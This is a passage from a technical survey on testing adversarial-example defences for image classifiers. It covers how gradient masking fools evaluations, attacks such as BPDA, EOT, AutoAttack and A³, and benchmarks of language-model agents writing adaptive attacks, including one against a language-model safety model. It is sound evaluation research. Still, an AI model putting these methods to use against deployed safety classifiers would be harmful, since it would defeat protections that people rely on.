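Against Goodfellow's staircase, for example, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and then steps as if the staircase weren't there. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Using the stand-in on the forward pass too would be simpler, but the attack would then target a different network. Athalye and colleagues found that the simpler version worked far less well on one defence and not at all on another.

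Thermometer encoding shows how large the effect can be. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ size of 0.031, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass, and the figures fell to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding did better than 30%, probably because the encoded network had trained against a weak attack. The original paper's results had hinted at the problem, since adversarial examples made on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

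For random defences, the remedy is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. If t is a random transformation of the image, the attacker follows the average gradient over n random draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, had been tested only against attacks that take a single gradient step. An attack that averaged gradients over ten random draws at every step reduced its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031. Another defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture. Its inventors had reduced its accuracy to 32.8% and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced it to 0%.

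In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced severe gradient masking without rounding or randomness, which a reader can spot in the description of a defence. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch (one pass through the training data) with a tiny learning rate. The combined network is fully differentiable, and the denoiser has a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients get through.

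The combined network kept the classifier's clean accuracy, and PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered it by only a few points. Auto-PGD and FAB also did badly, but a variant of BPDA could fool the network nearly 100% of the time. The recipe worked on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with several types of classifier. Real adversarial training usually takes dozens of epochs, so such a large apparent gain in robustness from one epoch or less should make an evaluator suspicious.

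### k-winners-take-all and the Square Attack warning

Square Attack is in AutoAttack partly to catch cases like these, and it made the most difference on the k-winners-take-all network, which replaces ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k = 2, the values are (5, 4.0, 3.9, 1), and the next layer adds the first two and subtracts the third. The output is 5 + 4.0 = 9. If a tiny change to the image turns the middle values into 3.95 and 3.96, the layer keeps the third value instead of the second, and the output drops to 5 − 3.96 = 1.04. The gradient at the original image is correct as long as the layer keeps the same two units, but it contains no information about the jump.

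This network's reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack. In a separate check on 500 images, Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with ten restarts and twice the usual number of queries, and measured 8.0%. The two similar Square Attack results suggest that most of AutoAttack's error on this network came from stopping the random search too early.

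Croce and colleagues based a warning on this case. It appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images out of 10,000. The absence of a warning doesn't prove that the gradients are sound, because Square Attack may have failed as well.

The same applies to an older checklist. Athalye and colleagues described five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
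- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation size don't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but many later papers treated a defence that showed none of the signs as cleared. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. According to its inventors, it shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without it on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked both at 4/255:

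| Network | PGD, 10 steps | The same with EOT, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 50.94% | no change, as nothing is random |
| With noise | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to raise robust accuracy by almost ten points but had lowered it by more than six. Four other versions of the method also scored lower than the network without noise. Ten-step PGD is a weak attack, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower in every cell, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values.

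Visual checks can also mislead. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence had a high but plausible score under AutoAttack. Large adversarial changes to its images also looked meaningful to people, which suggested that attacks could follow its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) showed that the defence masked its gradients, and an attack adapted to it reduced robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Gradients that work for large changes may still be useless for the small changes that the threat model allows.

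### Random networks

If a network is random, the evaluator first has to decide what robust accuracy means, because the network may get the same changed image right on one run and wrong on the next. Suppose the best adversarial change to an image fools the network on 70% of runs. The image's contribution to robust accuracy depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result for this image |
|---|---|
| Average over many runs | 30% correct |
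| Majority vote over many runs | Wrong |
| The attack must succeed ten times out of ten | Counts as robust in 97% of tests |
| The attack may try ten times and needs one success | Counts as broken in more than 99.99% of tests |

No single rule for scoring a randomised defence is right for every purpose. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one success, while for one who gets a single try, the average success rate matters. Croce and Hein averaged over five runs. Athalye and colleagues also tried the rule that favours the defender most, which counts an attack as successful only if the defence fails ten times out of ten. Under that rule, random resizing still had an accuracy of 0% and activation pruning stayed below 10%, so the choice of rule hardly matters for those two defences.

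The standard version of AutoAttack can overestimate or underestimate the robustness of a randomized network. Noisy gradients weaken the attacks, which makes the score too high. But the code also checks the network's answer only once after each attack, so a chance misclassification counts as a successful attack and makes the score too low. If a network classifies an image correctly 95% of the time whatever the attacker does, four independent checks will mark the image as broken in about 19% of tests.

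The "rand" version averages gradients with EOT, but the attack can still get stuck if the average loss is itself jagged. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that averaging gives a better estimate of the gradient at the current image but no information about the gradient a short distance away. Against randomised defences, cross-entropy has an advantage over losses that compare only the top classes. Croce and Hein note that maximising it lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, which helps when one misclassification isn't enough.

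#### A random choice among three networks

Boytsov and colleagues combined randomness with hidden gradients. Square Attack was partly effective against a single classifier with their denoiser, so they trained three and had the system pick one at random for each query. The scores that guide Square Attack can then improve just because a different network processed the query.

On CIFAR-10, with adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, the random ensemble's accuracy was 90.8% (±2.5 points) under AutoAttack but 18.2% (±3.6 points) under an adapted attack, designed with full knowledge of the system. The AutoAttack figure is 17 points higher than the best on RobustBench, which doesn't accept random networks. With ordinary classifiers behind the denoisers, accuracy under the adapted attack was close to zero.

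Boytsov and colleagues had run AutoAttack without knowing that it could fail on random networks. The code prints a warning and suggests the "rand" version, but they describe the warning as easy to miss. Switching to "rand" might not have helped much, since it contains only gradient attacks. They also mention that a network can be random by accident. In the PyTorch library, a model left in training mode by mistake keeps switching units off at random during testing.

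#### The 82.6% figure

Papers With Code 2's *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10*, a community ranking, puts a randomised network first with 82.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. A smaller version of the same network is second with 81.22%, and the next method has 68.06%. The figures come from Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*. Their network divides each layer into blocks of units. In each block, it picks one unit at random to pass its value on, and the others output zero. The probabilities are given by a softmax over the units' values, so in a block with values 2 and 1, the first unit is picked about 73% of the time.

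Panousis and colleagues trained these networks with ordinary PGD adversarial training and tested them at 8/255. These are the results for their narrowest and widest networks:

| Test | Narrowest | Widest |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.00% | 92.26% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 81.87% | 84.30% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the same architecture with ReLU | 49.24% | 55.78% |
| AutoAttack | 74.71% | 82.60% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, with EOT | 79.67% | 82.55% |
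| Auto-PGD, DLR, with EOT | 76.15% | 79.00% |

By the paper's own results, 82.6% is too high, because a single attack with averaged gradients (EOT) lowered the widest network's accuracy to 79.00%. Panousis and colleagues call the decrease under EOT negligible and take it as support for their method. But there are several reasons to doubt that the true figure is even close to 79%.

One reason to doubt the result is the size of the gain. Replacing ReLU with a random competition raised accuracy under PGD by 28.5 points on the widest network, with no extra training images, and raised clean accuracy by almost seven points. The current leader on RobustBench, a much larger network trained with extra images, reaches only 73.71% robust accuracy. Another reason is the paper's explanation that random sampling "obstructs an adversary from attacking the model". Gradient masking also obstructs an attacker,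 and this doesn't imply that adversarial examples are rare.

EOT may also have been the wrong tool. The formula for EOT assumes that the random draw doesn't depend on the image. Here it does, because changing the image changes each unit's chance of winning. If q_s(x) is the probability of a set of winners s, and L_s(x) is the loss with those winners, the gradient of the average loss has two parts:

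∇ₓ Σ q_s(x) · L_s(x) = Σ q_s(x) · ∇ₓL_s(x) + Σ L_s(x) · ∇ₓq_s(x)

Averaging the gradients from many runs gives only the first part and misses the second, which shows how to make harmful winners more likely. During training, the network uses a smooth approximation of the draw that keeps both parts. If the attacks also used that approximation, this objection doesn't apply, but the paper says only that the network draws samples directly at prediction time.

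No independent test of the 82.6% figure seems to have been published. A reasonable test would use BPDA, replacing the random winner on the backward pass with a probability-weighted average of the units. It would also include transferred adversarial examples and a version of Square Attack that averages over many runs. Until someone does this, the figure's first place in a ranking means very little, because it is an upper bound that nobody outside the original group has tried to lower.

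#### Oscillating neurons

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent random classifier, with better checks of its robustness. Its units behave like coupled oscillators that start in random positions, each pulling its neighbours towards a common rhythm. Without adversarial training, the network reached 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the "rand" version of AutoAttack at 8/255.

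Habibi and colleagues then looked for signs of gradient masking. PGD reduced accuracy further with more steps, as it should. Square Attack left accuracy at 81.81%, higher than the gradient attacks did, which they describe as expected. But adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred to their network reduced its accuracy to 70.59%, six points lower than AutoAttack did, without using the network's gradients. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adapted attacks may lower the figure further.

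The training method also helped less in the transfer test than under AutoAttack. It first trains the network, without labels, to predict one altered view of an image from another. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 64.98% to 76.63%, a gain of 11.7 points. On the transferred examples, it raised accuracy from 67.05% to 70.59%, a gain of 3.5 points. Some of the gain under AutoAttack may therefore come from gradients that are harder for the attack to follow.

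### Purification and other computation at test time

Some defences process each image heavily before classifying it. Purification defences do this to try to remove the adversarial change, usually with a model that has learned what natural images look like. PixelDefend, an early example, searches near the input for a more probable image. Its inventors reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 0.031, and thought a direct attack was impractical because the gradient would vanish when propagated back through the search. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the search on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

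Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially. They first looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, because a perfect search for the closest match would return such an image unchanged and the classifier would then misclassify it. They found these examples on MNIST, so the principle behind the defence gives no protection. In practice the search is imperfect and often returns a different image, which happens to undo the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

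Newer purification methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds random noise to the input to drown out the adversarial change, then removes the noise and classifies the result. This makes the defence both random and slow to compute. The "rand" version of AutoAttack needs 20 gradients at each of 100 iterations, for two losses, or 4,000 gradients per image. If purification takes 100 steps, the attack needs about 400,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion model per image. Evaluators without enough compute for this have to test fewer images, average fewer gradients or approximate the backward pass, and the last two can weaken the attack.

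Habibi and colleagues list scores for two purification methods under the "rand" version on CIFAR-10, 71.29% for DiffPure and 70.47% for a later method by Lee and Kim. They list no results from adapted attacks, so we can't tell how far these scores are from the methods' true robustness. The improved success check in *AutoAttackFix*, described earlier, raised the attack's success rate on diffusion purification by up to ten points without changing how the attack searches. An error of that size from the success check alone makes scores near 71% hard to compare with those of ordinary networks, where AutoAttack doesn't have this problem.

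AutoAttack doesn't always fail on defences of this type. ME-Net rebuilds each image from a random selection of its pixels before classifying it. Its inventors reported robust accuracy of 52.8% with adversarial training and 40.8% without. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein got 26.3% and 18.2%, though they tested only 1,000 images because of the computation required. These figures are still upper bounds, but they are far better estimates than the original ones.

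In test-time adaptation, the network adjusts its weights or internal values to each image or batch it receives. An attacker who computes gradients on the unadjusted network is therefore attacking a slightly different network, but the attack may still succeed. Croce and Hein's adversarial examples for the JEM classifier without its refinement steps also fooled the version with ten steps in nearly every case. Attacking the simple version and transferring the result takes little computation, and it gives an evaluator a first check on whether the extra steps improve robustness. There is no agreed procedure for a full test, though Croce and colleagues named one as a possible future project for RobustBench.

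### Dummy classes

A defence can also leave the gradients intact and change how the network's outputs map to answers. Dummy-class defences give a network with K classes 2K outputs, so that each real class has a dummy partner. During training, the network learns to put clean images in the real class and adversarial examples in the matching dummy class. At test time, the system converts any dummy prediction back to its real class. If an attack moves a picture of a cat from "cat" to "dummy cat", the system still answers "cat".

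Suppose that, after some steps of an attack, the logits for a picture of a cat are 3.5 for cat, 5 for dummy cat, 2.5 for dog and lower for every other class. The usual margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, is 3.5 − 5 = −1.5, so a standard attack registers a success. But the defence counts dummy cat as cat, so the relevant margin is the higher of the two cat logits minus the highest of the rest, which is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the attack isn't close to changing the answer.

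Whether AutoAttack underestimates or overestimates robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts successes. Using AutoAttack's own count over all 2K outputs would make robust accuracy too low, because harmless moves to the dummy partner count as errors. But AutoAttack also stops attacking an image after its first success. If the evaluator then runs the complete system on the resulting images, many of them get the right label again, and robust accuracy comes out too high. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe this second error in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*.

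Their attack pushes down both cat logits at once. It adds up two cross-entropy losses, one for the real class y and one for its partner y + K, with weights α and 1 − α:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_{y+K})))

The larger of the two logits gets more weight. With the cat logits above and c = 2, about the best value found, α is 0.05, so 95% of the weight goes to lowering "dummy cat". If the attack lowers "dummy cat" below "cat", the weight shifts back to "cat". A very large c would make the attack work on only one logit at a time, which was less effective. Both losses use the rescaled logits from the earlier work on rounding errors.

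Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT, a dummy-class method, combined with three forms of adversarial training at 8/255. The longer version of their attack also tries each wrong class as a target.

| Training combined with DUCAT | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
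| CIFAR-10, consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 72.29% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

On the first network, AutoAttack's accuracy estimate was almost twice as high as it should have been. A figure caption in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for this comparison, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap is about 30 points either way. The new attack beat AutoAttack's result after three steps. PGD with the margin loss did worst, leaving accuracy at 73.03%, compared with 62.71% for PGD with cross-entropy. This is probably because the margin loss is directed entirely at raising the score of the strongest rival, which here is the dummy partner.

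An evaluator might get much of the benefit without a new attack by merging each pair of outputs into one, keeping the larger logit, before running AutoAttack. AutoAttack would then count successes correctly, but the gradient would still pass through only one of the two logits at a time, much like DAWA with a very large c, so the measured robustness would probably be somewhat too high.

DUCAT was designed to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training, and its clean accuracy of 88.81% is high for a ResNet-18. But an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Croce and Hein's 2020 test had a clean accuracy of 83.34% and a robust accuracy of 43.21%, so DUCAT seems to have gained about five points of clean accuracy and lost at least 13 points of robust accuracy. This comparison is rough because the training recipes differ in other ways.

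Dummy classes don't break any of RobustBench's three entry rules, and none of AutoAttack's automatic warnings checks whether two outputs stand for the same answer. An evaluator has to learn whether they do from the description of the defence.

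## Attacks designed for one defence, by people and by AI agents

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every network, so it can't adjust to an unusual feature of a defence, such as dummy classes. The designer of an adaptive attack studies the defence first and changes the attack to suit it. This takes time and expertise, and researchers disagree about how much of the work a fixed test can replace.

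### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues argued for adaptive attacks in their 2019 guide, a year before AutoAttack appeared. Researchers had developed the existing attacks, and chosen their default settings, against earlier defences, so there was a good chance the attacks would work badly on a new one. Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation that uses only such attacks "of very limited utility". They ask the inventors of a defence to try as hard as they can to break it once it is finished.

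They also compiled a checklist of mistakes they had seen in published evaluations, sorted roughly by how serious and how common the mistakes are. These are some of the checks:

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Give the attack the complete defence and a loss that suits it | Otherwise the attack is aimed at a different system |
| Raise the perturbation size until the attack always succeeds | If some images survive huge changes, the gradients are probably useless |
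| Double the number of iterations | If more attacks then succeed, the first run was too short |
| Compare attacks image by image | Averages can hide images that only one attack breaks |
| Run a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack | If either does better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack isn't working properly |
| Attack a similar network without the defence | If this fails too, the attack code may be faulty |

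Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, did not meet all of them. In the first item, Carlini and colleagues tell readers not to follow the list mindlessly. They included each check because it would have exposed several defences that were later broken, so a new defence can fail in a way the list does not cover.

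### Thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. To check how good these tests were, they picked thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS that illustrated different ideas, and reported on every one.

They circumvented all thirteen defences. For most, accuracy under attack fell to that of a comparable network without the defence. They contacted all the inventors. All but one team replied, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

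The inventors of nearly all these defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues did better without new techniques, and in every case their attack was simpler than the ones in the original paper. They started with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and made it more complicated only if that failed, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack isn't working.

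One of the most complicated defences combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only one varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone lowered the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, they then fooled both the classifier and the detector every time by making the changed image's features match those of an ordinary image from another class. They also noticed that the defence's randomness made it misclassify unchanged images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the answer was wrong.

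Another lesson is to attack the whole defence at once. One method compressed each image before classifying it, to protect against changes to a small number of pixels. Its inventors made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and showed that compression undid them. They reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST for changes of up to 55 pixels, although 25 pixels are enough to change which digit a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues ran the standard Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on the compression and the classifier together, with no other modification. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended network.

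### A detector that caught the standard attacks

"The Odds are Odd", a detector for adversarial examples, shows why the choice of loss matters so much. Its inventors assumed that random noise affects a network's output more on an adversarial example than on an ordinary image. The detector adds noise to the input many times and measures how much, on average, each rival class i catches up with the predicted class y:

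average of (zᵢ − z_y) with noise, minus (zᵢ − z_y) without noise

If any rival catches up by more than a set threshold, the system rejects the image. Here is how this works with invented numbers, one rival class and a threshold of 4:

| Image | Lead of predicted class, no noise | Average lead with noise | Rival catches up by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 5 | 1 | Accepted |
| Made with PGD | 25 | 12 | 13 | Rejected |
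| Made with Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 | Rejected |
| Made to resemble an ordinary image's logits | 6 | 4 | 2 | Accepted |

PGD keeps raising the loss, so the network becomes far more confident in the wrong class than it is on ordinary images. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the class boundary, where a little noise easily changes the answer. Both patterns are unusual, and the detector had caught most of the adversarial examples its inventors tried, including some made with EOT, which averages gradients over the noise.

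Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy isn't consistent here, because beyond a certain point a higher loss makes detection more likely. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore produce images that the system rejects.

Their solution was to pick an ordinary image x_t from another class and search for a changed image x′ with nearly the same logits, by minimising

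‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖₂²

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the defence's inventors had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. The attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the attack images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new loss over the noise, the detector caught none, although it rejects some ordinary images by mistake. EOT had done little for the inventors because they had used it with the wrong loss.

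The classifier behind this detector had no protection of its own. Tramèr and colleagues expect that this attack would probably fail if the detector were combined with an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to make such a classifier produce the logits of an image from another class. They leave open how robust that combination would be.

### A warning sign in the original results

Sometimes the published numbers already show that a test went wrong. One of the thirteen defences used a group of networks, each trained to give a yes-or-no answer. It chose the class that best matched the pattern of answers, much as an error-correcting code repairs a damaged message. Its inventors reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ size of 0.031, and almost 40% at 0.5. But accuracy at 0.5 can't be above 10%, because an attacker can turn every image into the same grey. The inventors had cited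 the same results as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients, because accuracy fell quickly as the perturbation size grew.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in a row, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary steps and switched to the margin loss, which reduced accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.031 to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes, restarted the attack five times and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way.

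### Where the two sides agree

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Croce and Hein instead concluded from similar failures that researchers needed a test that works "reliably and autonomously". The thirteen defences partly support Croce and Hein's view, because nearly all of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks and missed weaknesses that better attacks found. Telling people to design their own attacks is therefore not enough.

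Both sides accept that a defence can pass a fixed test without being robust. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a "minimal test", and Carlini and colleagues say that resisting non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient. The two sides differ mainly on why evaluations fail. Croce and Hein emphasise badly tuned attacks, while Tramèr and colleagues emphasise attacks that don't fit the defence.

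Each explanation is right for some defences. Both groups attacked the CIFAR-10 defence that replaces the usual training loss. Tramèr and colleagues first tried dividing the logits by a constant, which only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%, and then designed a loss that brought it below 0.5%. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.00% without anyone studying the defence. But on the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy, while an attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 random points left 0.16%.

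It therefore makes sense to run the fixed test first, because a defence that fails it doesn't need an attack designed for it. The harder work of designing one is only needed if the defence passes. RobustBench allows for these later attacks by ranking defences by their accuracy under the best known attack.

### Searching for an attack automatically

Even in attacks designed by hand, a computer does most of the work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) says the best way to attack most image defences is for a person to write some code and then run it. The main question about automation is therefore how much of the person's part a program can take over.

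In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) noticed that most adaptive attacks combine existing parts. Their program, A³, searches through such combinations. It can choose from eight attacks, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the components of AutoAttack, and vary their settings and losses. It can also make the network easier to attack by removing a layer or by using BPDA, which replaces a layer with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

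The program first looks for a change to the network that makes it easier to attack, using Auto-PGD as a trial attack. Then it tries 64 versions of the attack on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one version is left. It sets aside the images on which this attack succeeds and searches for another attack on the rest, until it has a sequence of three attacks. It always checks the resulting images on the original network, so a badly chosen change can waste time but can't produce a false success.

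Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences. On ten of them, A³ lowered robust accuracy 3.0 to 50.8 points further than AutoAttack did, even with BPDA added to AutoAttack where a defence needed it. The two attacks gave similar results on the others, and differed by at most 0.08 points on five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench.

Some of the advantage came from extra computation. On one defence, the default search beat AutoAttack by only 1.35 points. With a larger time limit it beat AutoAttack by 47.21 points, but the attack it found took 38 hours to run, compared with less than three hours for AutoAttack.

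Yao and colleagues also compared the program with attacks that people had designed. In the table, an attack on either detector has to fool the classifier and get past the detector.

| Defence | AutoAttack | A³ | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector based on the network's confidence | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector that looks for unusual responses to changes in the image | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

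Against the first defence, the program needed a sequence of eight attacks to do better than people. With the usual three, it reached 39.54%. For the second, Yao and colleagues had removed the type of attack already known to work, to see whether the program could find another. Against the last defence, it succeeded with a fairly weak version of PGD. The weakness helped because the attack didn't make the network suspiciously confident.

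These results contradict the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, at least for tuning and combining known methods. But people chose the parts to combine after studying earlier attacks, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is incomplete and that they automated only part of the process. The search may still fail against a defence that takes a new idea to break, as dummy classes did.

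### Agents that write their own attacks

A language-model agent can read a defence's code and write new code to attack it, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of parts. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well agents do this. They filtered 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code and tried to run each one. Most still didn't work after a few hours, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. That left 46 papers with 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified versions of published defences from a Google course, written to be easy to analyse.

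For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images that stay within the usual perturbation limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attack.

The scores for the two newest entries in this table come from the conference version of July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025):

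| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Research-code defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Success on the simplified defences is a poor predictor of success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 break almost the same number of simplified defences, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many defences in real code.

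Much of the difficulty lay in getting the defences to run and obtaining gradients from them. Of the 51 research-code defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22, so it never began an attack on the other 29. It carried out a one-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with an iterative one. None of the agents in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Human experts have similar trouble with research code. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner evaluated the ICLR defences in 2018, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them.

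The table compares the results of the best of the preprint's six agents on particular defences with what people achieved. The comparison is rough because the benchmark may contain simplified or differently trained versions of some defences.

| Defence | Clean accuracy in the benchmark | Best agent | Best attack by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0.16% or less |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | Under 5% |
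| Replacement training loss | 94.0% | No working attack | Under 0.5% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 11% |

The agents did well against k-winners-take-all, where AutoAttack does badly, but made no progress against the replacement training loss, which AutoAttack defeats completely. They probably failed more because of trouble with the code than because the defence is strong. An evaluator could combine the two methods by having an agent prepare the network and then running AutoAttack on it.

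Probably no attacker can score 100% on the benchmark, because some of the defences work. One of them is TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. The best agent lowered the accuracy of TRADES from 85.4% to 57.2%, not far from the 53.08% that Croce and Hein measured with AutoAttack. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the accuracy would have to fall below 42.7%. The average accuracy across all defences reflects such partial successes. It was 63.5% under attack by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 85.8% without an attack.

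Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers, which an agent might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't significantly raise its success rate.

No one seems to have published scores for models released in 2026. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 37% is therefore a result for agents from mid-2025, and current ones would probably do much better, especially since so many of the failures came from ordinary software problems. Before this benchmark appeared, agents had improved from 4% to 55% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, in less than a year.

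More recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent that designed and tested attack algorithms without human help reached success rates of up to 80% against one safety model, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the "minimum bar" for testing a defence. For image classifiers, the minimal test would then include an agent's best attempt at an adaptive attack alongside AutoAttack.

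## How accurate and how costly AutoAttack is on ordinary robust models

Most networks on RobustBench are deterministic and adversarially trained, and have gradients that an attack can follow. On these networks, stronger attacks usually lower the robust accuracy AutoAttack reports by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Nobody knows exactly how much AutoAttack overestimates the true robust accuracy, because measuring that would require tight certificates, which exist mainly for small networks or small perturbations. A full AutoAttack run on one of the largest networks takes several days on a single GPU, so many researchers shorten it.

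### What certificates can confirm

On the certified MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 93.96%. The certified lower bound is 93.32%, so only 64 of the 10,000 images remain undecided. The network's inventors had reported 96.38% using a weaker test, which is between 2.42 and 3.06 points too high. Targeted Auto-PGD alone gave 94.88%, up to 1.56 points too high. Square Attack alone gave 93.97%, almost the same as the full AutoAttack.

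The CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, which leaves 40 images that are neither certified nor successfully attacked. But both networks were trained to be easy to certify, which may also make them easier to attack accurately. On CIFAR-10, this training lowers clean accuracy so much that the network has little in common with those at the top of the leaderboard.

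Ordinary networks are harder to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which first computes bounds on the logits, as Weng and colleagues did. If the bounds don't settle an image, the verifier picks a ReLU unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and computes tighter bounds for each. With unlimited time, repeated splitting would decide every image, but in practice the verifier has to stop at some point, and the number of cases grows quickly with the size of the network. The networks in that paper have seven layers, while the leading networks on RobustBench have 70 or more.

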